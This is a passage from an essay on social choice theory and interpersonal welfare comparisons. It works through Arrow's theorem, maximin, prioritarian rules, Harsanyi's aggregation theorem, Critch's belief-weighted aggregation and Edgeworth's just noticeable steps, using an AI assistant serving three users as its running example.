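Maximin also ignores how much people other than the worst-off stand to gain or lose. Priya would lose 20 points by moving from frank to gentle, but a loss of 2,000 would not change the result as long as she stayed above Wei. All three people would also rather have the earlier lottery between frank and refer than the gentle answer, which counts against applying maximin only to outcomes.

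The utilitarian sum favours frank, as before, and needs unit comparisons but not level comparisons. Suppose Tom and Wei are both 20 points better off than we thought, whichever answer they get. Every total rises by 40, so frank's is still the highest. But the worst-off person now has 20 under frank, 10 under gentle and 0 under refer, so maximin switches from gentle to frank. A developer who knows only the sizes of gains and losses can therefore use the utilitarian sum but not maximin.

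A common unit doesn't determine how much each person should count. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that Arrow's conditions and unit comparability together permit any weighted sum in which no weight is negative and at least two are positive. Making the weights equal requires a separate condition, anonymity.

It also isn't enough to know who gains more. Priya could gain more from frank over refer than Tom loses, and more than Wei loses, but less than they lose together. A utilitarian therefore needs to know how many times bigger one person's gain or loss is than another's. Roberts proved that if a rule meets the other conditions but can use only the order of people's gains and losses between the two options being compared, it must give equal weight to two people and ignore everybody else.

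Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, but that large enough gains to better-off people can still outweigh it. One such rule, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises each person's welfare to a power before adding:

u₁ʳ + u₂ʳ + … + uₙʳ, where r is between 0 and 1.

With r = 1/2, the rule adds square roots and selects gentle. As r gets closer to 1, the rule gives less priority to the worse-off, and above about 0.72 it selects frank. Choosing r is a moral judgement that no measurement of Priya, Tom and Wei could settle.

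This rule needs a real zero. If we add 100 to every number, frank scores 31.4 and the other two answers score about 31.0, so the winner changes from gentle to frank. Under full comparability, this change counts as harmless, so the rule needs more than full comparability. It works on a ratio scale, where the only harmless change is to multiply everyone's welfare by the same number. That multiplies every score by a common factor, so the winner stays the same.

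We could also get around Arrow's theorem if the only comparison we could make between people were whether an answer leaves each of them above or below a shared minimum. We could then choose the answer that leaves the fewest people below the minimum and let a person named in advance break ties. Governments count the poor in much the same way. This rule is crude because it treats someone just below the minimum like someone far below it.

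### How much choice full comparability leaves

Full comparability supports both the sum and maximin, but Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed in 1978 that a few more conditions rule out nearly all compromises between them. Their theorem covers groups of at least three people and keeps unrestricted domain, social ordering, independence and anonymity. It strengthens the Pareto principle so that a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody counts as an improvement. It also requires minimal equity, which means that someone who will be best off in any case doesn't always get their way, and separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it.

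Any rule that meets all these conditions is either leximin or a rule that ranks outcomes by the utilitarian sum whenever their totals differ. Blackorby and Bossert report that replacing minimal equity with continuity, which means that tiny changes in welfare can't cause jumps in the ranking, leaves only the utilitarian sum. Replacing full comparability with level comparability leaves only leximin. Roberts notes that without minimal equity, a rule that favours the best-off person also meets the remaining conditions.

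The result depends heavily on separability, the condition that people whose welfare is the same under two options don't affect how those options rank. A rule that scores each option by half the average welfare plus half the welfare of the worst-off person violates this condition. Suppose Priya and Tom have their usual numbers for frank and gentle, and Wei has the same welfare either way. If Wei is at 0, frank scores 5 and gentle scores 2.7. If Wei is at 40, frank scores 11.7 and gentle scores 12.3. Wei's welfare therefore determines which option ranks higher, even though the choice doesn't affect him. This seems like a fault if the aim is to settle a conflict between Priya and Tom, but it seems more reasonable to someone who cares about inequality in the whole group, because whether Tom is the worst-off person depends on Wei's welfare.

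Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, don't require separability, and find that full comparability then permits combining the average with many measures of inequality. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define an AI policymaker as aligned if it always maximises expected future social welfare. For full comparability, they list only the minimum, the maximum and the sum as ways to measure that welfare. The list omits combinations of the average with a measure of inequality, so a designer who relied on it would think there were fewer options than there are.

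Even without separability, full comparability is restrictive. Roberts gives the example of two people for whom welfare levels of 10 and 10 are equally as good as 8 and 14. If we halve everyone's numbers and add 5, the first pair stays at 10 and 10 and the second becomes 9 and 12. If we instead double the original numbers and subtract 10, the first pair again stays the same and the second becomes 6 and 18. Under full comparability, neither change can affect how the pairs compare, so all three unequal pairs must be equally as good as 10 and 10. This rules out the view that inequality gets disproportionately worse as it grows.

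Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, trace part of this restrictiveness to a flaw in Sen's method. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 40 and 70 under option X, and 50 and 50 under option Y. A planner chooses X because the total is higher. Then everyone's welfare actually halves, to 20 and 35 under X and 25 and 25 under Y. The planner thinks nobody should fall below 30, so she now puts the worst-off person first and chooses Y. A statistician then halves the unit of measurement, which restores the original numbers. This doesn't change anyone's welfare, so the planner must still choose Y. But independence requires her to choose X, because the numbers are the same as at the start.

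Her policy seems reasonable, and it fails only because the framework doesn't record which scale the numbers are on. Sen noticed in 1977 that his method couldn't distinguish a real rise in everyone's welfare from a switch to a smaller unit. Morreau and Weymark fix this by making the scales part of the rule's input, which allows many more rules. So we are less constrained to choose between leximin and the sum than the Deschamps-Gevers theorem suggests.

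### Assuming that people are comparable

All these theorems start from numbers that are already comparable to some degree and work out which rules can use them. They give no reason to think that Priya's 30 and Tom's 10 are in the same unit. Sen treated this as a separate question. He thought theorists had largely solved how to build comparisons into rules, but that the question of what information to base the comparisons on would get only a qualified answer.

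Hall and colleagues ask designers of automated systems to decide how far they can compare people's losses, choose an objective that those comparisons allow, and publish the assumption with the design. One of their examples is an electricity grid that can't take all the power its customers' solar panels produce, so the operator must limit what each customer feeds in. If the operator can compare losses in a common unit, and losing a unit of power harms every customer equally, it should minimise the total cut. If it can tell only who is hit hardest, it should minimise the largest cut. If it can't compare customers at all, they recommend maximising the product of customers' gains over a worst-case benchmark, which gives up part of independence.

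Their suggested reason for assuming a common unit is that all the customers have identical rooftop installations and face the same tariff. A developer whose users include Priya, Tom and Wei can't rely on a shared tariff, and would need other evidence that a point of welfare means the same for each of them.

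## Harsanyi's argument that a rational combined objective must be a weighted sum

The rules in the previous section require welfare numbers that are already comparable. The economist John Harsanyi seemed to reach the utilitarian sum without them in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences and the combined ranking are rational about risk, and that the combined ranking respects unanimous preferences. It follows that the combined ranking must order options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

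### The theorem

The theorem is about a fixed group of people and all the lotteries over a set of outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises:

- Each person's ranking of the lotteries meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The combined ranking of the lotteries meets them too.
- If everyone likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, A ranks at least as high as B in the combined ranking. If someone also strictly prefers A, it ranks strictly higher.

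Take any von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the n people. Then there are positive weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ such that the combined ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses a weaker third premise, which requires only that the combined ranking place two options level when everybody is indifferent between them. Weights can then be negative, so the objective could count a sociopath's wish for an option against that option. Economists have extended the theorem to people who can't rank every pair of options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses that work and adds rules of its own.

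Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this result. Its independence of irrelevant alternatives condition limits how the combined ranking may change from one set of preferences to another, and Harsanyi considered only one set.

### Why the utilities have to be added

An example with two people and four outcomes shows why. Priya and Tom both have a utility of 0 under the status quo. Outcome A raises Priya's utility to 1 and leaves Tom's at 0, outcome B raises Tom's to 1 and leaves Priya's at 0, and outcome C raises both to 1. We can also set the combined objective to 0 at the status quo.

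Now compare a coin flip between A and B with a coin flip between C and the status quo. Either way, Priya has an even chance of 1 or 0, and so does Tom. Both are indifferent between the two coin flips, so the combined ranking must be indifferent too. Because it ranks lotteries by expected value,

½ × W(A) + ½ × W(B) = ½ × W(C) + ½ × 0,

which means that W(C) = W(A) + W(B). Helping both people is worth exactly as much as helping Priya plus helping Tom. Other lotteries settle the smaller amounts. A 30 percent chance of A, with the status quo otherwise, is worth 0.3 to Priya and 0.3 × W(A) to the combined objective. So W(A) is Priya's weight and W(B) is Tom's.

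This rules out the square-root rule from the previous section, which scored the gentle answer 7.6, refer 6.3 and frank 5.5. Everyone prefers the earlier 36-to-64 lottery between frank and refer over the gentle answer, but the lottery scores only 6.0 if we average the scores of its two outcomes, so the rule goes against a unanimous preference. We could instead add the square roots of people's expected utilities, which are 10.8, 6.4 and 6.4. The lottery then scores 8.3 and beats the gentle answer, but it also beats both frank and refer, and no expected-utility maximiser can rank a lottery above all its possible outcomes.

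### Why this matters for an AI system

Alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. If a system does this, and its objective also respects unanimous preferences between lotteries, its designers can choose only how much weight each person's utility gets. Pitis points out that these weights must be the same in every situation, so the system couldn't, for example, give Tom extra weight whenever he is doing badly.

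A similar result holds for reinforcement learning, the training method in which a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows that, except in degenerate cases, a single reward function can't make a system always put one aim first and use a second only to break ties. A designer who wants to give one group of users strict priority would need something other than one ordinary reward function.

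The assumption that advanced AI will maximise expected utility is disputed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents don't have to maximise expected utility and that developers can build useful systems whose preferences no utility function represents. For such systems, Harsanyi's second premise is a design choice that needs its own defence.

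### Where the comparison between people goes

The theorem implies that weights exist but does not determine their values. In the table, Tom and Wei each keep their earlier utilities and a weight of 1.

| Priya's utilities for frank, gentle and refer | Priya's weight | Weighted totals for frank, gentle and refer |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 10, 0 | 1 | 30, 20, 20 |
| 10, 3.3, 0 | 3 | 30, 20, 20 |
| 10, 3.3, 0 | 1 | 10, 13.3, 20 |

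The first two rows describe the same objective. If we multiply Priya's utilities by any positive number k and divide her weight by k, the totals, her choices and the assistant's choices all stay the same. The third row describes a different objective, under which the assistant refers everyone to a doctor, and it also meets Harsanyi's premises. The theorem rules out the gentle answer, as the lottery already did, but it doesn't determine which of the other two answers is right.

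To choose, the developer has to compare people, and the weights express that comparison. But a weight is ambiguous. Priya's weight of 3 in the second row could mean that the choice of answer matters three times as much to her as to Tom, or that it matters equally to both and the developer decided to count Priya three times.

Greaves calls this criticism "well taken". Harsanyi could write the objective as an unweighted sum only because he was free to choose each person's scale so that every weight equaled 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from his theorem and adds conditions that fix the weights by putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. Harsanyi himself imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the group.

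The philosopher John Broome has suggested that the weights come before comparisons of welfare between people. On this view, we first judge which outcomes are better overall, and "Priya gains three times as much as Tom" gets its meaning from that judgement. Nebel, who quotes Broome in a forum comment, disagrees and prefers the view that there is some independent way to compare people's welfare. Broome's view wouldn't help a developer who wants to know how much Priya gains in order to decide which outcome is better.

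### Whether gambles measure welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a separate objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights. Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that come from people's choices between gambles, and those numbers may not measure welfare. The theorem therefore may not justify utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, although Harsanyi thought it did.

Suppose we can measure welfare independently, and two people are each indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and a coin flip between 100 and 0. If we assign a utility of 10 to a welfare of 100 and a utility of 0 to a welfare of 0, their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for 25 is 5. With equal weights, Harsanyi's objective has the same value whether each person gets 25 or one gets 100 and the other gets 0, because the utilities add up to 10 either way. Total welfare is 50 in the first case and 100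 in the second, so Bentham would have chosen the second.

Sen complained that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). Weymark added that whether the objective is a plain sum depends on how we write it. If we wrote the same objective in the example using welfare numbers instead of utilities, it would add up square roots of welfare and look like a rule that gives priority to the worse-off.

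Harsanyi replied that refusing to call these numbers welfare, while still using them to choose policies, was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves gives him a better defence, comparing the question to whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. If all the packages are cubes, everyone agrees which are bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to width, surface area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. She thinks "well-being" was probably just as vague before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose a precise meaning for it.

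Greaves also looks for a scale that doesn't depend on choices between gambles. One could count the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or measure whatever in the brain turns out to produce happiness. But nobody knows whether either method would work, and we have no particular reason to expect either to measure how much a change matters to someone. Choices between gambles at least reflect people's judgements about that.

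I would be a mistake to conclude that nothing practical depends on the dispute.

Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", and she may be right about the word. But a developer who also asks people how strongly they feel will have a second set of numbers, which can lead to a different answer from the first.

Fleurbaey and Mongin show that the theorem is also a problem for traditional utilitarians. Suppose a utilitarian ranks outcomes that are certain by total welfare and wants to rank lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises, which the example shows she can't do. She prefers either unequal outcome to 25 each, so she must also prefer a coin flip between the two unequal outcomes to 25 each. But both people are indifferent between that coin flip and 25 for certain, so the Pareto principle requires her to be indifferent as well.

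In general, if people's welfare can vary independently, she can satisfy the premises only when their welfare numbers are also von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. She must therefore reject a premise or accept that preferences over gambles measure welfare. Greaves objects that this argument assumes welfare is a definite, independent quantity, which Greaves doubts. Even if the argument works, it doesn't determine the weights.

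### Reading the comparison from an objective's choices

The weights and utilities are impossible to separate only because the combined objective maximises expected utility. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, keeps Harsanyi's assumption that each person maximises expected utility but drops it for the combined ranking. That ranking may instead score each option with several sets of weights and keep the lowest score. Examples include maximin and a mixture of average welfare and the welfare of the worst-off person.

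Suppose an assistant follows maximin, and Priya, who starts out worse off than Tom, sees her situation improve while his stays the same. Each improvement raises the assistant's score until she is as well off as Tom, after which further improvements add nothing. This turning point shows where the objective counts the two as equally well off. If we doubled Priya's numbers and left Tom's alone, the same formula would put the turning point in the wrong place. A weighted sum has no turning point, so it doesn't reveal how Priya's scale compares with Tom's.

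Mononen proves that the choices reveal both the utilities and the weights if every shift of utility from one person to another would change the score in some situation. For rules that mix average welfare with the worst-off person's welfare, this condition fails only when the rule uses the average alone. Whether the result extends to other kinds of rule is an open question.

In principle, an outsider could therefore work out how some AI systems compare their users' welfare by studying the systems' choices. This would be useful for an audit, but it would show only which comparison the developer had built in. It wouldn't help a developer who is still designing the objective, because there would be no choices to study yet.

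### Fairness and lotteries

Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose an assistant can give the last appointment of the day to either of two patients who need it equally. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. With equal weights, each allocation scores 1, and so does a coin flip between them. According to the theorem, flipping a coin is therefore no better than giving the appointment to the first patient. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives both patients a chance.

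This is an objection to making the combined ranking obey expected utility theory, which doesn't allow a coin flip to be better than both of its possible results. It doesn't count against the Pareto principle, because the first patient would rather have the appointment for certain and the second would rather have the coin flip.

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair draw and losing through favouritism are different outcomes. If the description of each outcome includes how the assistant reached it, the theorem allows a preference for the coin flip. But a designer who can redescribe outcomes this freely can make almost any choice fit the theorem.

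Another objection to the Pareto principle concerns fairness, and the two coin flips in the proof illustrate it. The flip between A and B always leaves one person better off than the other, while the flip between C and the status quo always leaves them equal. Priya and Tom are indifferent between the two flips because each considers only their own chances. Someone who cares about equality could reasonably prefer the second flip, and would then have to reject the principle for gambles.

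The same reasoning could justify the gentle answer. Before the draw, all three people prefer the lottery between frank and refer to the gentle answer, but after the draw at least one of them is certain to get their worst answer. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish between judging a policy before the uncertainty is resolved and judging it afterwards. A developer who cares mainly about how people end up might choose the gentle answer even though everyone prefers the lottery beforehand.

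*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what objective to give a powerful AI system, argues that the premises are so basic that designers should give up any equality term that conflicts with them. That conclusion is hasty, because the objection to the Pareto principle is an argument against one of the premises. The post is more persuasive when it warns that twice as much utility isn't twice as much goodness. Some discomfort about unequal utilities may come from confusing them with unequal incomes or happiness.

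### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. That is reasonable for roulette, but people betting on a horse race usually disagree about the horses' chances. Users of an AI system will similarly disagree about how likely many of its effects are.

Suppose a trial will soon show whether frank answers make patients less anxious. Priya and Tom consider an agreement: the assistant will be frank if they do, and will refer people to a doctor if they don't. Compared with keeping a compromise, each gains 10 if the trial goes their way and loses 15 if it doesn't. Priya is 80 percent sure that the trial will favour frankness, so she expects to gain

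0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5.

Tom is 80 percent sure of the opposite, so he also expects to gain 5. Both want the agreement. But whatever the trial's result, one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 15. With equal weights, the total is always −5, so no probability could make the agreement worthwhile. An objective that used Priya's probabilities would favour the agreement only if her weight were more than twice Tom's.

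Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that this is a general problem. When people's beliefs and utilities differ enough, a combined ranking that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous strict preferences must follow one person, a dictator. With the stronger Pareto principle in Harsanyi's third premise, no such ranking exists. Abandoning expected utility theory doesn't easily solve the problem. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considered a wide class of alternatives and found that consistent aggregation was possible only if everyone maximised expected utility and had the same beliefs.

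Another response is to weaken the Pareto principle. Mongin called agreements like Priya and Tom's "spurious unanimity", because people support the same option for conflicting reasons. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, apply the principle only where people come ever closer to agreeing about the probabilities. This weaker principle is enough to restore the utilitarian sum, and it leaves open which beliefs the group should adopt.

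### Weights that follow accurate predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, kept the full Pareto principle and asked how an AI system must act to satisfy it when its owners have different beliefs. In the main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green.

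If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't follow it. Whatever the colour, that robot splits the cake if neither weight is more than twice the other, and otherwise gives it all to the person with the larger weight.

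Critch proved that to avoid passing up improvements of this kind, the system must use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the system has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. If two people have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

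So over time the system gives more weight to the wishes of whoever predicts better, as well as to their predictions. The shift can be fast. If three independent observations like the cake's colour all favoured Alice, her weight would be 729 times Bob's. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to settling a bet.

The bet is the kind of agreement that Mongin considered spurious, so the two responses conflict. Critch had in mind countries or companies that are negotiating over a shared system and might refuse to cooperate unless each finds the terms attractive. That is a good reason to let them bet, but it doesn't apply well to an assistant for the public, because someone with mistaken beliefs about medicine would lose influence over how the assistant treats them. Pitis also notes that the bargain is bad for the group when the system has better information than the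 people it serves, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs into agreement instead.

Critch's result also doesn't determine the starting weights, only how they must change afterwards. Even a system that serves only Alice never passes up a change that would help one person without hurting the other, because any change that helped Bob would make Alice worse off. Setting the starting weights still means comparing welfare between people.

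### People who differ in patience

In 2023, Pitis found a related problem that arises when people share the same beliefs but differ in how much they care about the future. The paper's example combines two aims, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by a tenth.

Working every day scores 3.00 in total. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which scores 3.20. But if the system repeats this calculation tomorrow, playing for one more day will look best again, so it ends up playing every day, which scores only 1.00. Pitis proves that when people can differ in patience, no combined objective can meet Harsanyi's conditions and also ensure that the system always carries out its own plans, unless the objective's rewards depend on what has already happened.

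To keep to the original plan, the system has to remember when it started and reduce the weight on play relative to work by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, each day. On the second day, play counts for 0.25 and work for 0.27, so the system chooses work. If the two aims belonged to two people who share a household robot, the less patient person's influence would shrink every day. Pitis also considers systems that give up some of this consistency to treat later generations more fairly.

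## What could make one person's gain comparable with another's

Harsanyi's theorem implies that a developer should add up weighted utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. To illustrate the problem, we can keep Tom, Wei and Priya on their earlier scales, from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. Tom's and Wei's utilities each have a weight of 1, and Priya's have a weight of w.

| | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor |
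|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | w | w/3 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Wei | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total | w | 1 + w/3 | 2 |

The referral has the highest total when w is below 2, and the frank answer when w is above 2. If equal gains should count equally whoever gets them, w is how many times more the choice matters to Priya than to Tom or Wei. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to find a number like w.

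### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi proposed comparing people's welfare by imagining being each of them, and *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) sets out the method. An observer imagines having Priya's health, income and social position, together with her tastes and values, and then does the same for Tom. The observer then decides which life she would rather have. Economists call this preference "extended" because it covers being other people as well as the observer's own prospects.

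The observer's preferences between gambles turn extended preferences into numbers. Suppose the observer gives 1 to being Priya with a frank answer and 0 to being Priya with a referral. If the observer is indifferent between being Tom with a referral and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of being Priya with a frank answer and a 20 percent chance of being Priya with a referral, Tom's referral gets 0.8. Suppose Tom's frank answer gets 0.4 in the same way. The difference between the best and worst answers is then 1 for Priya and 0.4 for Tom. If it is also 0.4 for Wei, w is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, and the assistant should be frank. Harsanyi required the observer to accept each person's own preferences, so she can decide how the three people's scales compare, but not that Tom would be better off with the frank answer.

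A second observer might place Tom's two lives at 0.1 and 0.9, and find the same distance for Wei. That makes w 1.25, which favours the referral. Harsanyi's method therefore has to assume that all observers have the same extended preferences. He argued that the same psychological laws shape everyone, so observers who knew enough would agree. But an observer can know exactly why Tom came to dread survival figures and still have to decide how bad it would be to live with that dread. If she has always hated uncertainty, she may find Priya's referral worse than other observers do. If she has to set that attitude aside too, it isn't clear what she could base her choice on.

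Adler finds two more faults. First, an observer can't imagine acquiring some facts about another person. An observer born in 1980 can't have been born in the first century BC without being somebody else. Second, an observer may prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it. Adler imagines a society of five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. An observer who cares about everyone equally might not mind whether she is the poorest or the richest, since the society is the same either way. Her indifference doesn't show that the poorest and the richest are equally well off.

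Adler's alternative replaces empathy with sympathy. Instead of imagining that she is Tom, the observer asks what she would want for him if she cared about him, given his tastes and history. This avoids the problem about birth dates. But by caring about Tom and Priya, she can work out only which answer to want for each of them separately. To compare the two, she also needs to judge how well off each of them is, and Adler's account does use the observer's judgements of well-being. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, reviews both methods and concludes that neither lets us compare the strength of different people's preferences.

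Adler doesn't expect sympathetic observers to agree, so someone has to combine their views. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that combining them leads to a problem like Arrow's, and recommend avoiding it by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* argues that, depending on the details, a theory built on extended preferences will either contradict the ordinary view that satisfying people's own preferences makes them better off, yield too few comparisons, or take on other odd commitments. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, agrees that such preferences can't support comparisons, but blames the assumption that all information about well-being must come from preferences. Broome argues that this assumption must be false because we plainly can compare people's well-being.

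Imagination could still be useful evidence, even if it doesn't define what we are comparing. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that people routinely compare themselves with their own past and future selves, as when they say they became happier after leaving a job. Tastes can change a great deal over a lifetime, so these comparisons are a little like comparisons between people. Pivato suggests that each of us may judge accurately within a neighbourhood of people psychologically close to us, and shows how to join such local comparisons into a wider system if they are consistent with each other. To compare Priya with Tom this way, a developer would need a chain of people between them, each psychologically close to the next, and small errors could add up along the chain.

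### Inferring feelings from behaviour

People often compare preferences without elaborate imagining. *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* (Rossi 2006) discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children must share one can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. They agree to have the chowder because they both think Adam cares more.

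Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, prove that two people can agree completely about whose preferences are stronger while both misjudge each other. Such agreement can still seem like good evidence, especially between people who know each other well, and Narens and Luce suspect that it is the main reason we believe in comparisons at all.

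Suppose the original numbers are correct: Priya's frank answer is worth 30 to her and Tom's referral is worth 10 to him. Priya overestimates Tom's feelings by a factor of four, and Tom underestimates Priya's by the same factor. She compares her 30 with a supposed 40 for him, and he compares a supposed 7.5 for her with his 10, so both conclude that Tom has more at stake. They will agree about every other comparison too. When they add up the value to both of them of the frank answer, the gentle answer and the referral, Priya gets 30, 34 and 40, and Tom gets 7.5, 8.5 and 10, so both choose the referral. The true totals are 30, 16 and 10, so the frank answer is best and the referral is worst.

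Two people could reach this kind of agreement without learning anything about each other's feelings. In one process that Narens and Luce describe, one person proposes a set of comparisons and the other accepts it. A different proposal would have led to a different agreement. Adding a third person could help test whether the agreements reflect more than convention. If Priya and Tom agree that her stakes are twice his, and Tom and Wei agree that Tom's are twice Wei's, then Priya and Wei should independently agree that Priya's are four times Wei's. If each pair had merely adopted its own convention, there would be no reason to expect their ratios to be consistent in this way. However, a whole community that shared a convention could also pass the test.

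A developer might look for better evidence in faces, voices, heart rates or brain activity. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, asks what would follow if we had all the evidence of this kind we could want. Suppose a scanner gives a reading that rises whenever a person's welfare rises. Between their worst and best answers, Priya's reading goes up by 60 points and Tom's by 20. These readings fit a theory in which Priya has three times as much at stake as Tom, but they also fit one in which each of Tom's points stands for three times as much welfare as one of Priya's, so that they have equal amounts at stake. To rule out the second theory, we have to assume that welfare turns into readings in the same way for everyone. No further reading could confirm that assumption, because we would need to interpret the new reading too.

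List compares this with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" if the rest of the translation were adjusted to fit. Quine thought that no evidence about what speakers say and when they say it could decide between the two. Yet people do translate, because they adopt conventions that pick out one translation. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer some conventions to others. List thinks comparisons of welfare can work in the same way, so they are possible even without decisive evidence. If two people behave alike in every way we can observe, the simpler theory is that they feel alike. Harsanyi also thought it was bad science to suppose a hidden difference between them.

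Rossi doubts that the theory is simpler in any way that matters. Adam's choices depend on how strongly he feels about chowder relative to tomato soup, and Eve's depend on her own relative feelings. Adding a comparison between his feelings and hers doesn't change the behaviour the theory predicts, so it explains nothing more. Rossi also questions whether simplicity is evidence that a theory is true or only makes it more convenient. Gandjour recounts a different defence by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can't interpret other people's behaviour without projecting some of our own mind onto them, so comparison is part of understanding anybody. Weintraub replied that this only forces us to use the same scale for everyone, which doesn't show that the same number represents the same strength of feeling in each person.

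I find Rossi's objection convincing for choices but weaker for the scanner, because a theory of how brains produce feelings might well be simpler if it applied to everyone. Even then, Harsanyi's principle covers only people who are alike in every observable way, and Priya and Tom aren't. If Tom speaks calmly about a prognosis that terrifies him, a system that judges by his voice will underestimate how much is at stake for him. To correct for this, the developer would have to know how Tom's expressions relate to his feelings, which is what the evidence was supposed to reveal.

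### Counting noticeable steps

Edgeworth proposed the just noticeable improvement as a unit of pleasure. People might be able to count these improvements, because nobody can notice arbitrarily small differences in how they feel, so there is a limited number between one state and another. Edgeworth held that all such improvements are equal, whoever has them, and called this "a first principle incapable of proof". Ng, in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, derives the principle from other assumptions and describes using it to measure happiness. If Priya would notice 12 improvements between the referral and the frank answer, and Tom and Wei would each notice 5 between their worst and best answers, w is 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4.

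The steps may not be equally valuable, though. Someone who pays close attention to their moods may notice 12 steps where someone else notices 5, even if the change matters just as much to both. A defender can reply that an improvement too small to feel isn't an improvement in happiness. That would show only that one step is the smallest gain that can matter to a person, not that Priya's smallest gain is worth the same as Tom's.

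Ng also argues that people who think comparison is impossible rely on something like a belief in souls. If minds are the work of brains, then comparing two people's happiness should be possible in principle, however hard it is now. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one person's mind can't be known by another. But even with a complete description of two brains, we would still need a rule for turning brain activity into amounts of happiness, which brings back List's assumption.

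Measurement is also difficult. Ng admits that it is much harder to measure happiness than to find out what people prefer, and for most policies would rather add up what people are willing to pay. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), however, argue in *Weighted Utilitarianism* that real consumers' choices contain more information than the idealised choices in textbooks, enough in principle to compare differences in utility between people.

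Edgeworth's own work shows how badly comparisons can go when nobody can check them. In the version that Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs, a person's pleasure is

k × (f(y) − f(β)),

where y is the amount of stimulus the person receives, β is the least that gives them any pleasure, and k is their "capacity for pleasure". The function f rises more and more slowly, so if everyone has the same k and β, equal shares produce the most pleasure. If f is a logarithm and one person's k is twice another's, the best division of £300 gives the first £200 and the second £100.

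Edgeworth inferred people's capacities from their supposed place in evolution. He wrote that a famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, was never meant "to count for one", then applied the same reasoning to human races, classes and sexes. Baccini argues that this inequality was part of the theory from the start. Edgeworth had not counted anyone's just noticeable steps, so this isn't evidence against them. But an AI developer who estimated users' capacity for welfare could make the same mistake and just as easily present the result as science.

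### Comparing what people have

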